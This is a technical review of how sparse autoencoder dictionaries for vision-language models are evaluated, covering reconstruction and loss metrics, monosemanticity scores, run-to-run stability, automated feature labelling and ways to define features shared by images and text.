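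Comparing two dictionaries by FVU is fair only if they have the same size and the same L0. Zhao and colleagues matched both when they compared SAE++ with a Matryoshka autoencoder on Qwen3-VL-4B. With 3 active features, the FVU was 0.0063 for SAE++ and 0.0058 for the Matryoshka autoencoder; with 12, it was 0.0034 and 0.0033. The choice of method made little difference, but using 12 active features instead of 3 cut the error by more than 40 per cent. The evaluation tokens also have to match. Batra and colleagues got their lowest FVU by training on text tokens only, but those tokens are closer to what their starting dictionaries already covered.

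### Active and dead features

For a set $T$ of tokens of one type, L0 is the average count of active features:

$$L_0(T) = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T} \#\{\,i : f_i(\mathbf{x}_t) > 0\,\}$$

TopK fixes L0 in advance, so L0 is informative only under the other sparsity rules. If it is much higher on image tokens than on text tokens, the dictionary may lack suitable features for images and reconstruct them from many poorly fitting ones. *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports both high error and many active features for text dictionaries on image tokens in early layers. *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs* (2025) measures error and L0 separately for image tokens, text tokens and text-only runs.

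For dead features, one counts three groups: features never active on image tokens, never active on text tokens, and never active on either. Only the last group is dead. The sample has to be large enough, since a feature that is active on a share $p$ of tokens stays silent on all of $N$ tokens with probability

$$(1-p)^N \approx e^{-pN}$$

A 95 per cent chance of seeing a feature at least once requires about $3/p$ tokens, where $p$ is the fraction of tokens on which the feature is active. A feature active on one text token in 100,000 therefore requires 300,000 text tokens, or roughly 4,700 VQAv2 pairs at 64 text tokens each. The same pairs contain about 2.7 million image tokens, which is more than enough for an equally rare image feature.

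### Loss recovered

A small reconstruction error can still remove something the model needs, and a large one may be harmless. To find out, one runs the model, replaces the activations at one layer with their reconstructions, and lets the later layers continue from there. Let $\ell_{\text{orig}}$ be the model's normal loss in predicting the next text token, $\ell_{\text{SAE}}$ its loss with the reconstructions, and $\ell_{\text{zero}}$ its loss with zeros in their place. Then

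$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{\ell_{\text{zero}} - \ell_{\text{SAE}}}{\ell_{\text{zero}} - \ell_{\text{orig}}}$$

Rajaram and colleagues computed this on held-out captions from ShareGPT4V, replacing the text tokens, the image tokens or all tokens. They describe the results as fairly competitive with those of dictionaries for text-only models.

The ratio can be misleading for image tokens in later layers. In a made-up example, the normal loss is 1.00. At layer 8, zeroing the image tokens raises the loss to 3.00 and using their reconstructions raises it to 1.10, so the loss recovered is 0.95. At layer 20, zeroing raises it only to 1.04 and the reconstructions to 1.01, so the loss recovered is 0.75. The layer-20 dictionary scores lower even though it raises the loss by only a tenth as much. In LLaVA-NeXT 7B, zeroing the image tokens has little effect on the output after layer 12. Reports should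 therefore give all three losses along with the ratio.

Captions also contain many words that the model can predict from the preceding text, such as the "of" in "a photograph of", so an average over all words can hide missing visual detail. One remedy is to compute the loss only on words that are much harder to predict without the image, such as "red" in a caption about a red bus.

### Accuracy on benchmarks

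Benchmark questions test whether the model can still perform tasks using the reconstructions. Rajaram and colleagues ran their replacement test on three benchmarks: MMMU, which has college-level questions from many subjects; MMMU-Pro, a harder version of MMMU; and A-OKVQA, which has questions about photographs that require general knowledge. Accuracy held up when they replaced only the image tokens with reconstructions. When they replaced all tokens, accuracy fell to near chance and the model no longer gave coherent responses, so it had lost more than the ability to pick the right option.

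The good result for image tokens is weaker evidence than it seems. If the model hardly uses the image tokens after layer 12, even a bad dictionary would do little harm to accuracy at layers 16, 20 and 24. The model may also be able to answer some questions without the image. Zeroing the image tokens at the same layer and measuring accuracy again controls for both problems. If accuracy is 36 per cent normally, 35 with reconstructions and 34 with zeros, the reconstructions have lost half of what the image tokens contributed to accuracy.

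For the collapse with all tokens replaced, training four dictionaries would separate Rajaram and colleagues' explanation, the caption-heavy training data, from the alternative that about 5 active features are too few:

| Training text | About 5 active features | About 50 active features |
|---|---|---|
| Captions only | the published setting | recovers if sparsity was the problem |
| Captions and multiple-choice questions | recovers if the data was the problem | recovers in either case |

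The multiple-choice questions used for training would have to come from different datasets than the test questions. The existing dictionaries can also be checked without retraining. If text-token FVU is low on captions and high on multiple-choice prompts, that would support the data explanation. One could also exempt the opening token from replacement, since a bad reconstruction of that one unusual vector might be enough to disrupt the model. Replacing only the question, only the answer options or only the final position could show where the damage occurs.

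### The monosemanticity score

None of these tests measures whether a feature stands for a single concept. Pach and colleagues introduced a monosemanticity score for this, which is high when a feature is active on images that resemble each other. A separate image encoder provides the cosine similarity $s_{nm}$ between images $n$ and $m$. The activations of feature $k$ are rescaled to lie between 0 and 1 and written $\tilde a_n^k$. The score is the average similarity over all pairs of images, weighted by how active the feature is on both:

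$$\mathrm{MS}_k = \frac{\sum_{n<m} \tilde a_n^k\, \tilde a_m^k\, s_{nm}}{\sum_{n<m} \tilde a_n^k\, \tilde a_m^k}$$

For example, two photographs of buses might have a similarity of 0.9 to each other, and a photograph of a cat might have a similarity of 0.1 to each bus. A feature with rescaled activations of 1 and 0.8 on the buses and 0.1 on the cat would then score 0.75. If its activation on the cat were 0.9 instead, it would score 0.36.

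Pach and colleagues checked the score against human judgement with 1,000 questions. In each, people saw two sets of images and chose the one more focused on a single thing. Their choices agreed with the score 82.8 per cent of the time overall, but only 56.6 per cent of the time when the two scores differed by less than 0.1, which is little better than guessing.

All of this work was on vision encoders, and most of it took the similarities from DINOv2, a self-supervised encoder. Fewer active features gave higher scores but worse reconstruction. $R^2$ was 31.3 per cent with 1 active feature and 74.9 per cent with 50, so the score means little without the FVU. The best score in a dictionary is also a poor summary, because a feature active on only two near-identical images scores close to 1, and a larger dictionary is more likely to contain such a feature. In the widest dictionaries, which had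 64 times as many features as dimensions, the best feature scored 1.00 at every layer tested, although scores across the whole dictionary were lower than in narrower ones.

Liao and colleagues extended the score to text in their study of Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They embedded the image regions and pieces of text on which a feature was active with SigLIP 2, an encoder for both images and text, and compared the embeddings. In their ordinary dictionary at layer 15, features active on both images and text scored 0.492 for images and 0.869 for text. The gap was about as large at layers 5, 10 and 20.

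They conclude that single-concept features are harder to learn for images. That may be true, but the image and text scores may not be on the same scale. The texts were one-sentence image descriptions written by a single model, which probably resemble each other even when their subjects differ. Scoring randomly chosen image regions and randomly chosen text in the same way would give a baseline for each. If random text scored 0.8, a score of 0.869 would be unimpressive.

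### Penalties based on image regions

Liao and colleagues' two penalties on scattered features work with 20 regions per image, which depend mainly on attention and only slightly on distance. For each feature $j$ and region $g$, they take the feature's activations on the patches of that region and compute the length $s_j^g$ of this list of numbers. With $F$ features and $G$ regions, the penalties are

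$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{exclusive}} = \frac{1}{F}\sum_{j=1}^{F}\Big(\sum_{g=1}^{G} s_j^g\Big)^2 \qquad\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{group}} = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{g=1}^{G}\sum_{j=1}^{F} s_j^g$$

They set every positive activation to 1 before computing the penalties, so that training reduces how often features are active and not how strongly.

If a feature is active on four patches of one region, $s$ is $\sqrt{4} = 2$, and the feature adds $2^2 = 4$ to the exclusive sum. If it is active on one patch in each of four regions, it adds $(1+1+1+1)^2 = 16$. The exclusive penalty therefore pushes each feature towards a single region. The group penalty encourages neighbouring patches to share features, because four patches of a region add 2 to the group sum if they all use the same feature and 4 if each uses a different one.

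The researchers also trained with each penalty alone. They measured how well features overlap with regions and how similar the sets of active features are within a region.

| Penalties | Overlap of features with regions | Agreement between patches of a region |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.524 | 0.199 |
| Exclusive only | 0.568 | 0.080 |
| Group only | 0.522 | 0.211 |
| Both | 0.555 | 0.153 |

The better overlap comes entirely from the exclusive penalty, which greatly reduces the agreement between patches. The group penalty restores only part of that agreement, so with both penalties, patches in the same region agree less than in the ordinary dictionary, even though the group penalty is meant to make them agree more.

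Reconstruction hardly worsened, with explained variance staying above 0.99 at 180 to 215 active features per token, compared with 256 in the ordinary dictionary. But as the pooled example shows, explained variance is weak evidence of how well text tokens are reconstructed unless it is computed on them separately.

At layer 15, the penalties raised the image score of features active on both images and text from 0.492 to 0.518, and their text score from 0.869 to 0.881. The text score rose at all four layers, although the penalties apply only to image patches. However, the share of features active only on images also rose at layer 15, from 27 to 58 per cent, and their score fell from 0.479 to 0.441. As a result, the average image score across both groups, weighted by group size, fell from 0.488 to 0.473. This average rose clearly at layer 5, from 0.507 to 0.538, and fell slightly at layers 10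 and 20. At the deeper layers, the penalties may have done more to move less coherent features into the image-only group than to make features clearer.

### Features and plain neurons

A dictionary is worth training only if its features are easier to interpret than the model's own neurons. Rajaram and colleagues tested this by showing human raters examples of a randomly chosen feature or neuron at different activation strengths, separately for images and text. The raters either described what the examples had in common or marked the feature or neuron as uninterpretable. Features were only slightly more interpretable than neurons, and both were highly interpretable at all five layers.

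The study sampled only 25 features and 50 neurons. Even if it sampled that many at every layer, a true share of 80 per cent interpretable features could easily be measured as anywhere from 64 to 96 per cent. The study therefore can't establish a small advantage for either features or neurons, but it makes a large advantage for features unlikely, at least for these dictionaries with about 5 active features per token.

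Pach and colleagues' results on CLIP look completely different. The best original unit scored 0.01, while the best feature of a dictionary of the same width scored between 0.57 and 0.73, depending on the layer. Part of the difference is due to the baseline. Their original units are mostly individual coordinates of the residual stream, and there is no reason to expect these to be meaningful. Each coordinate also takes a middling value on almost every image, so after rescaling, nearly all pairs of images contribute to the score, which approaches the average similarity of the whole image set. Someone who looks only at the images that activate a coordinate most strongly might still see a pattern. A stricter comparison would use neurons from inside the MLPs and set all but their strongest activations to zero, so that they are active as rarely as the features.

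### Agreement between training runs

It is risky to treat a "bus" feature as part of the model if it appears in one training run and not in the next. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, measured how often this happens in text models. They trained dictionaries that differed only in their random starting values, then paired up the features one to one to maximise the total cosine similarity. They did the pairing once with the encoder vectors and once with the decoder directions, and counted a feature as found in both runs if both pairings gave it the same partner with a similarity of at least 0.7.

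By this standard, two dictionaries of about 32,000 features for the small model Pythia 160M shared 42 per cent of their features, and dictionaries of 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B shared 30 per cent. Agreement was lower with TopK than with ReLU and an L1 penalty, and it fell as the number of features or of active features grew. Zhang and colleagues' joint dictionary uses TopK, with 131,072 features and 256 active per token, and all three choices are associated with lower agreement. Many features that appeared in only one run had clear and accurate descriptions, so a good label is not evidence that a feature would appear in another run.

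Features that fail to reappear seem to matter less to the model. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 dictionaries on the text model GPT-2 and estimated each feature's chance of reappearing, which averaged about 75 per cent under a looser matching rule. Removing features that almost never reappeared did much less damage to reconstruction and next-word prediction than removing a quarter as many features that almost always reappeared. Together, the unstable features covered much the same part of the activation space in every run, so the runs apparently divided the same content differently. Unstable features were also active less than half as often as stable ones. In a joint dictionary trained mostly on image tokens, features for specific words are rarely active, so they are likely to be among the least stable.

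More training data keeps helping long after reconstruction has stopped improving much. Ghosh and colleagues, again using text models, compared dictionaries trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with a reference dictionary trained on 500 million. Reconstruction was close to the reference early on. For BatchTopK on Gemma 2 2B, the share of features that matched the reference under Paulo and Belrose's rule was 2.2 per cent at 5 million tokens, 16.9 at 25 million and 28.9 at 50 million. With ReLU it rose from 28.4 to 47.3 per cent.

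Even these figures may be too favourable. Two of the three example pairs in the study have the same position in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely unless the runs had the same random starting values. In *Ablating Archetypes*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) examined a type of dictionary with a reputation for stability and found that its runs had all begun with identical decoder directions. With different starting values, its runs converged more slowly than those of an ordinary TopK dictionary. They also warn that cosine similarities come out too high when all directions share an offset. On Pythia 160M, the average similarity between cluster centres of the activations fell from 0.36 to almost zero once they subtracted the mean.

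Batra and colleagues retrained their PaliGemma 2 dictionaries at eight layers with a different seed and data order. Both runs started from the same published text dictionary, and most features moved little from it, so high agreement between the runs was almost guaranteed. The average similarity between a feature's directions in the two runs was 0.93, and 84 per cent of features reached at least 0.9. Only 0.44 per cent had a better match at another position in the dictionary.

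The result is more informative for the features that did move. Batra and colleagues' ten main features for spatial relations come from a group of features whose similarity to their starting directions was at most about 0.88. These ten had an average similarity of 0.98 between the two runs, so both runs must have turned them in nearly the same direction. This is good evidence that the changes are reproducible from that starting point. Testing whether the features themselves are reproducible would require starting two runs from different random values, or from two independently trained text dictionaries, and counting matches separately for features active mainly on image tokens and those active mainly on text tokens.

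## Having a multimodal model label the features

A feature needs a name before anyone can use it in an explanation, even if it reappears in every training run. Zhang and colleagues had 131,072 features to name, so they used a large multimodal model. Their pipeline covers only image tokens. *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models* (Lanza, Lee and Wermter, 2026) later extended it to text tokens.

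### From activations to a label

For the layer-25 dictionary of LLaVA-NeXT-8B, the pipeline has six steps:

1. Run the model on 46,684 images, some from its own training data and some from other datasets such as COCO, and store the active features at each image token.
2. For each feature and each image, average the feature's activation over the 576 image tokens.
3. For each feature, pick the five images with the highest averages.
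4. Black out every patch of these images except those where the feature is most active.
5. Show the masked images to LLaVA-OneVision-72B and ask what the visible regions have in common.
6. Have a small text model, Llama 3.1 8B, shorten the answer, for example from a sentence about a feature that activates on train tracks to "Train tracks".

For a "bus" feature, LLaVA-OneVision would receive five mostly black images showing parts of buses. It is prompted to answer that it can't produce a description if the images show no meaningful pattern or only a few scattered spots. Without this option, it would probably give every feature a description, even if it had to invent one.

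TopK keeps the first step manageable by allowing only 256 active features on each image token. The 26.9 million image tokens therefore produce 6.9 billion activations to store, whereas a full table of all 131,072 features would have 3.5 trillion entries. Zhang and colleagues also used only the 576 tokens of each untiled image, although they had trained the dictionary on tiles too. Features for details that are legible only in the tiles, such as small lettering, may therefore appear inactive or get a wrong label.

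They evaluated 5,000 features, less than 4 per cent of the dictionary. Lanza and colleagues count 1,391 labels from this pipeline among the first 5,000 features, so 72 per cent have no label. Some of the unlabelled features are probably dead or too rare to appear in 46,684 images, and for others the labeller presumably found no common element. Lanza and colleagues' own run on 5,000 features took about 30 hours on two H100 processors. At that rate, labelling the whole dictionary would take more than a month.

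Zhang and colleagues label LLaVA-NeXT-8B's features with a separate model, LLaVA-OneVision-72B, which has nine times as many parameters. Good labels therefore show that the larger model can recognise what the patches have in common. They are no evidence that LLaVA-NeXT-8B could describe its own features, although the paper's title could give that impression.

### Scoring with segmentation and CLIP

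To check a label, Zhang and colleagues use Grounding DINO, which finds objects that match a phrase, and SAM, which traces their outlines. If $A$ is the set of patches where the feature is active and $S$ is the area that matches the label, the intersection over union (IoU) is

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{|A \cap S|}{|A \cup S|}$$

Suppose a bus covers 90 of the 576 patches, and the feature is active on 60 patches, 50 of them on the bus. The two areas together cover 60 + 90 − 50 = 100 patches, so the IoU is 50/100 = 0.5. Other made-up cases show how hard it is to interpret a lower score:

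| Label and feature | Active patches | Segmented patches | Overlap | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "bus", active on most of the bus | 60 | 90 | 50 | 0.50 |
| "bus", active only on its windows | 20 | 90 | 20 | 0.22 |
| "street scene", active only on the bus | 60 | 300 | 60 | 0.20 |

The label "bus" is nearly right for a feature that responds to bus windows. The label "street scene" scores about the same for a feature that responds to buses, even though it doesn't identify buses as what the feature responds to.

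The CLIP score is the cosine similarity between CLIP's embeddings of the label and the image, multiplied by 100. Zhang and colleagues average both scores over each feature's top five images and compare them with scores on five random images. They also asked GPT-4o and human experts whether labels were consistent with the highlighted regions.

| Type of label | IoU | CLIP score | CLIP score, random images | Accepted by GPT-4o | Accepted by humans |
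|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | 0.20 | 24.4 | 18.1 | 0.93 | 0.70 |
| Object | 0.19 | 24.0 | 18.2 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Part | 0.21 | 23.5 | 18.1 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Material | 0.39 | 24.1 | 18.1 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Texture | 0.21 | 20.9 | 18.4 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Colour | 0.10 | 20.3 | 19.6 | 0.92 | 0.60 |
| All | 0.20 | 23.6 | 18.2 | 0.89 | 0.75 |

The overall IoU is 0.20, against 0.005 for random images. Colour labels score worst, with half the overall IoU and a CLIP score only 0.7 points above that for random images. This may be partly because Grounding DINO detects objects and handles phrases like "bright glowing colour" poorly. Zhang and colleagues point out that some labels with a low IoU still seem accurate, such as one for written words that scored 0.10. But the human judges accepted only 60 per cent of the colour labels, so poor labels probably also lower the colour scores.

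### What the judges agreed on

The judges' figures are separate acceptance rates for GPT-4o and humans, although the paper's caption presents them as agreement between the two. They don't measure how often GPT-4o and a human gave the same verdict on the same label. GPT-4o judged 600 labels, 100 of each type. The humans judged 60, with two experts for each label, so the 0.60 for colour means 12 positive verdicts out of 20.

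With 60 labels, a measured rate of 0.75 is consistent with a true rate from about 0.64 to 0.86. GPT-4o's rate of 0.89 is just above that range, so GPT-4o is probably somewhat too lenient, most visibly on scenes, parts and colours. When a model is the judge, people should check a sample of its verdicts.

Both kinds of judge also had an easy task, because they only had to decide whether a label fit the highlighted region shown next to it. They would accept a vague label such as "parts of vehicles" for a feature that responds only to double-decker buses.

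### The comparison between layers

Zhang and colleagues also compared layers 8, 25 and 32, and found the highest IoU in layer 32. These results aren't directly comparable with their main results, because they trained new dictionaries for this comparison and analysed only 100 features. They report $k = 4096$ for these dictionaries. Elsewhere in the paper, $k$ is the number of active features per token, but here that would equal the number of dimensions in the residual stream, so they may mean the size of the dictionary instead.

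Layer 25 had an IoU of 0.31 in this experiment and 0.20 in the main results. This difference of 0.11, due to the change of settings and features, is larger than the difference of 0.09 between layers 25 and 32. If the dictionaries in this experiment were smaller, their features may have been broader and more likely to cover whole objects, which would raise the IoU. The three layers can still be compared with each other, though 100 features is a small sample.

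### Models that label their own features

In *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026) had models label features from their own image encoders. They trained dictionaries of 8,192 features on the encoders of Gemma 3 and InternVL3-14B. To label a feature, they gave the complete model a plain white image, added the feature's decoder direction at every position in the encoder, and asked the model to describe the highlighted element. If the model describes a bus, "bus" becomes the label. This method requires no collection of images, and the label depends on how the feature affects the output.

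They compared this method with labels from the five top images, which the same model also wrote. To test a label, they had an image generator draw pictures of it and measured whether the feature was more active on these pictures than on random photographs. The AUROC is the probability that a generated picture activates the feature more than a random photograph does, so 0.5 is chance. For a middle layer of Gemma 3's encoder, the results were:

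| Method | IoU | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| White image with the feature added | 0.211 | 0.675 |
| Top five images, other patches masked | 0.211 | 0.723 |
| Top five images with heatmaps | 0.198 | 0.791 |
| Top five images with heatmaps, feature added | 0.203 | 0.838 |

Self-labelling on a white image works, but less well than showing the model real examples, and combining the two works best. Labels improved steadily as the language model grew from 4 to 12 to 27 billion parameters. But when Ferrando and colleagues showed the 27-billion-parameter model the white image without adding any feature, it described a bird in flight. A self-written label can therefore include content unrelated to the feature, so it helps to first record what the model writes about the white image alone.

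Applying this method to the language-model layers could be difficult. Zhang and colleagues tried something similar, clamping 100 object features at layer 25 while LLaVA-NeXT described a white image, and the description changed for only 11 of them. They used a separate model to label their features, as did Lanza and colleagues and Batra and colleagues.

For text models, *Activation Oracles* (2025) trains a language model to answer questions about activation vectors inserted into its input, including the directions of dictionary features. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) finds that oracles fine-tuned from the model they examine can have blind spots for particular concepts. If such an oracle fails to name a feature, the concept may still be present.

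### Weak activations, small regions and context

A feature's top five images can misrepresent what it does at lower strength. Zhang and colleagues report that features for simple colours, shapes and patterns are strongly active on most images, so their top five images are a tiny and unusual sample. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) gives GPT-5.5 the top 25 images per feature, which makes chance similarities less likely but still leaves out weak activations.

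*Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), which studies image encoders, instead gives the labeller descriptions of patches together with activation scores from 0 to 10. In one example, the same feature scores 5 on a patch of grass and 6 on a patch of sky. A labeller given only the sky patch might have called it a sky feature. Given both patches and their scores, it has to find a description that fits both or report that there is none.

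The average over patches causes a different error. Suppose a "lettering" feature has an activation of 10 on the six patches of a bus's destination sign, and of 0.5 on 300 patches of a brick wall. The averages are

$$\frac{6 \times 10}{576} \approx 0.10 \qquad\qquad \frac{300 \times 0.5}{576} \approx 0.26$$

The brick wall ranks higher, although the feature is 20 times as active on the sign. If the top five images are all walls, the label will be "brick walls". Features that respond only to small things are also more likely to go unlabelled, because the model is told to give no description when only a few scattered spots are visible. Features that cover large parts of an image are therefore likely to be overrepresented among the labelled ones. Averaging over only the ten most active patches of each image would reduce both problems. Using only the most active patch would reduce them further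 but make the ranking depend on outliers.

The labeller can also name the wrong part of the picture. Ferrando and colleagues describe a feature for thin branches that the labeller called "Bird perched on a branch amidst blossoms", because the feature's top images contained birds. They examined the 300 features for which the top-image and white-image methods differed most in IoU. With heatmaps over the full image, the labeller labelled a background feature as an animal in more than 40 per cent of cases. With black masks, it did so in 6 to 8 per cent.

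That is a good argument for Zhang and colleagues' masks. But masks also remove information the labeller may need, and for Gemma 3 the heatmap labels had the higher AUROC. Lanza and colleagues kept the black masks and added the question and answer that came with each image. One could also show the labeller each image both masked and whole.

### A harder baseline

The comparison with random images makes the labels look better than they are. A feature that responds to something specific is inactive on most random images, so it has no active region and the IoU is zero whether the label is right or wrong. The baseline of 0.005 therefore mostly reflects how rarely features are active.

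It is more informative to keep the top images and swap the labels. Ferrando and colleagues did nearly this on 1,000 features, when they produced labels by adding a random direction or a different feature's direction to the white image:

| Source of the label | IoU | CLIP score (×100) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| The feature itself | 0.204 | 18.6 | 0.691 |
| Random direction | 0.149 | 17.9 | 0.439 |
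| A different feature | 0.138 | 16.1 | 0.448 |

A wrong label, taken from a different feature, still gets about two thirds of the right label's IoU. Many labels are probably broad enough to match large parts of almost any photograph, like "street scene" in the made-up example. These figures come from an image encoder and a different segmentation model, so they can't directly replace Zhang and colleagues' baseline. But they make it likely that an IoU of 0.20 is much less impressive than the 40-fold advantage over random images suggests. AUROC separates right from wrong labels much more clearly, because wrong labels score at about chance.

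### Labels for text tokens

A label based on images may not describe what the same feature does on text. Zhang and colleagues describe a feature whose top images show chairs. When they clamped it to a high value, the model wrote about a chairman. Researchers who start from a published text dictionary can sometimes borrow text labels from Neuronpedia, a public website for such dictionaries, but the labels may no longer fit after training on multimodal data.

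Lanza and colleagues labelled the first 5,000 features of Zhang and colleagues' dictionary separately for image and text tokens. For text, they took the five samples with the highest average activation over the text tokens, bracketed the active tokens and gave the labeller the passages with their images. They assigned 2,291 features to text, 470 to images and 132 to both. About four in five of the labelled features are text features, which a pipeline that uses only images would miss or mislabel. The other 42 per cent of the 5,000 features got no label.

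They also claim that their image labels are better than Zhang and colleagues'. For each feature's images, they had CLIP rank all the image labels. The feature's own label came first 45 per cent of the time with their labels and 15 per cent with Zhang and colleagues'. It was in the top five 79 and 31 per cent of the time, respectively.

Some of this gain probably comes from the number of labels. Lanza and colleagues' method produced at most about 720 image labels, compared with 1,391 for the other method, so each label had fewer competitors and fewer near-duplicates. Their method may also have left out the hard features. On a test that matched images with the six broad types of label, the two methods were almost equal, at 22.0 and 20.8, and the new labels did worse on colour. The ranking test would be fair if it drew the same number of labels from both methods, for the same features. It also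 uses the images that the labels came from, so it doesn't measure whether a label fits other images.

### Tests on held-out examples

A good label should make it possible to predict where else the feature is active. Batra and colleagues test this with GPT-4o-mini. It writes a one-sentence description from up to five top samples, each consisting of an image and text. Then it reads the description and decides which of a set of new samples match it. The set contains held-out samples that activate the feature and random ones from VQAv2. The score is

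$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

where $TP$ is the number of activating samples it accepts, $FP$ the number of other samples it accepts, and $FN$ the number of activating samples it rejects. Two of the published examples, a feature for the direction objects face and one for objects next to each other, both score 0.8.

Such a score is less impressive than it seems. If half the samples activate the feature, a label so vague that the model accepts every sample gets an F1 score of 0.67. Random negatives are also too easy to reject. Suppose a feature responds only to double-decker buses, but its label is "vehicles". The test has ten activating samples and ten random ones, and one of the random samples shows a car. The label scores 20/21 = 0.95. If the ten negatives show trucks and trams instead, it scores 0.67, the same as accepting every sample.

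Batra and colleagues found that heatmaps of the most relevant attention heads typically raised $F_1$ by about 0.2. But GPT-4o-mini received the heatmaps both when writing the descriptions and when testing them, so the heatmaps may have improved the descriptions or made the activating samples easier to pick out. Retesting the same descriptions without heatmaps would show whether the descriptions improved. Batra and colleagues treat the labels only as a qualitative check and review them lightly by hand.

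For text tokens, the usual tests are detection and fuzzing. In detection, a language model uses the label to predict which passages activate the feature. In fuzzing, it predicts whether the marked tokens in a passage fit the label. Lanza and colleagues' text labels scored 0.78 on detection and 0.80 on fuzzing, similar to the scores of labels for dictionaries of text-only models. They used a text-only model for scoring because the labeller had been given images and might have put visual details into the text labels.

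*Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) showed, for 500 features of a GPT-2 dictionary on Neuronpedia, that fuzzing scores can be high for reasons unrelated to the label. The activating passages there are nearly always cut so that the strongest token is in the middle. A rule that answers "yes" whenever the middle token is marked, without reading the label or the text, was right 97.9 per cent of the time, averaged over activating and other passages. The language models that did the scoring were right 83.8 per cent of the time.

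Chen had to reconstruct which tokens had marks, and the rule's score falls to 88 per cent if the marks on the non-activating passages are placed at random. The language models also show no sign of having used the shortcut, since they rarely followed it in the few cases where it gave the wrong answer. Still, a score of 0.80 is hard to interpret without knowing how a rule that ignores the label would do on the same passages. Chen recommends reporting the best such rule's score and running the test with shuffled labels. On passages cut at random points, one model's predicted activations correlated with the real ones at 0.331 when it had the right labels and at 0.013 when the labels were shuffled.

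*SAEExplainer* (2026) tests labels by showing people a feature's label and two texts with similar meanings, only one of which activates the feature. They then pick the text they think activates it. This would work just as well with similar images, such as photographs of buses and trams.

When a label fails, its scores can help to correct it. *DECODE* (2026), a tool for sorting text labels into good ones and ones that need revision, takes a high detection score and a low fuzzing score as a sign that the label gets the general context right but misses the specific tokens. On images, the same pattern would mean that a label fits the photograph but not the active patches, like the bird label for the branch feature. Users of the tool look for a pattern in the examples before they see the label, so that the label doesn't influence what they find.

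### A labelling protocol

For a joint dictionary, the following procedure avoids most of these problems at moderate cost:

1. Set aside half of the images and texts for testing. Keep all questions about the same photograph in the same half, because their image-token activations may be identical.
2. Label image tokens and text tokens separately, and allow the labeller to give no label. Show it strong, medium and weak activations along with their values. Rank images by their ten most active patches, and show each one both masked and whole.
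3. Test each label on held-out examples of the same kind of token, including weak activations. Make half of the negatives random and half near misses. Choose near misses for their similarity to the activating examples, not to the label, so that competing labels face the same test. Leave out heatmaps and other marks that could give away the answer.
4. Repeat the test with shuffled labels, and work out the score for accepting everything. Have people check about 200 labels, which is enough to measure an acceptance rate of 75 per cent to within about 6 percentage points.
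5. For image tokens and text tokens separately, report how many features were active, how many got a label and how many labels passed the test. Include the share of active features left unlabelled, because a labeller can raise its average score simply by skipping the difficult ones.

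## Counting the features that respond to both images and text

Researchers can count the features that respond to both images and text once a joint dictionary has separate labels for image tokens and text tokens. Lanza and colleagues assigned 132 of 5,000 features, or 2.6 per cent, to both. The same data would give anything from 0.5 to 90 per cent with a different similarity threshold or denominator, so such a percentage means little without its definition.

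### Four definitions of a shared feature

The weakest definition requires a feature to be active on at least one image token and at least one text token. Lou and colleagues count the features that meet this definition within a single input.

Many features are active on both image and text tokens by chance, especially if each token has many active features. If each token's 256 active features were chosen at random from Zhang and colleagues' dictionary, an input with 576 image tokens and 64 text tokens would have about 10,400 features active on both kinds of token. With a dictionary of 32,768 features and 5 active per token, it would have about 27. Features aren't activated at random in practice, so actual counts will differ.

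A stricter definition requires comparable activity on both kinds of token, after correcting for the larger number of image tokens. Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-Language Model Embedding Spaces*, use a modality score for this:

$$m_i = \frac{\bar f_i^{\,\text{image}}}{\bar f_i^{\,\text{image}} + \bar f_i^{\,\text{text}}}$$

In a joint dictionary, $\bar f_i^{\,\text{image}}$ would be feature $i$'s average activation over all image tokens, including those where it is zero, and $\bar f_i^{\,\text{text}}$ would be the same average over text tokens. A score of 1 means the feature is active only on images, 0 means it is active only on text, and 0.5 means the two averages are equal. In *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision–Language Embeddings*, Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026) make the stronger assumption that a truly shared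 concept has the same average energy in images and text.

That assumption is reasonable for a model like CLIP, which produces one vector per image and one per caption, but less so for token-level dictionaries. If a bus covers 90 of 576 patches and the word "bus" makes up 2 of 64 text tokens, a perfect "bus" feature is active on 15.6 per cent of the image tokens and 3.1 per cent of the text tokens. If it activates equally strongly on both, its modality score is 0.83. A strict cut-off around 0.5 would reject it only because the bus takes up a larger share of the image tokens than of the text tokens.

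The third definition compares the tokens on which the feature is most active. Lou and colleagues run the model on 1,000 sampled inputs and take each feature's five strongest text tokens and five strongest image tokens. They then compute a cross-modal weight:

$$\omega_k = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\frac{\mathbf{t}_i\cdot\mathbf{v}_i}{\|\mathbf{t}_i\|\,\|\mathbf{v}_i\|}, \qquad K = 5$$

Here $\mathbf{t}_i$ is the model's activation vector at the feature's $i$-th strongest text token, and $\mathbf{v}_i$ is the vector at its $i$-th strongest image token. The weight is high if the model represents the two sets of tokens similarly.

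These are complete activation vectors, and the feature may be only a small part of them. If its direction accounts for 0.3 of the length of both vectors, it adds 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 to their cosine similarity. The rest comes from the other active features and from any offset that all tokens share. Whether a weight of 0.4 is meaningful therefore depends on the weight for randomly paired image and text tokens, which should be used as a baseline.

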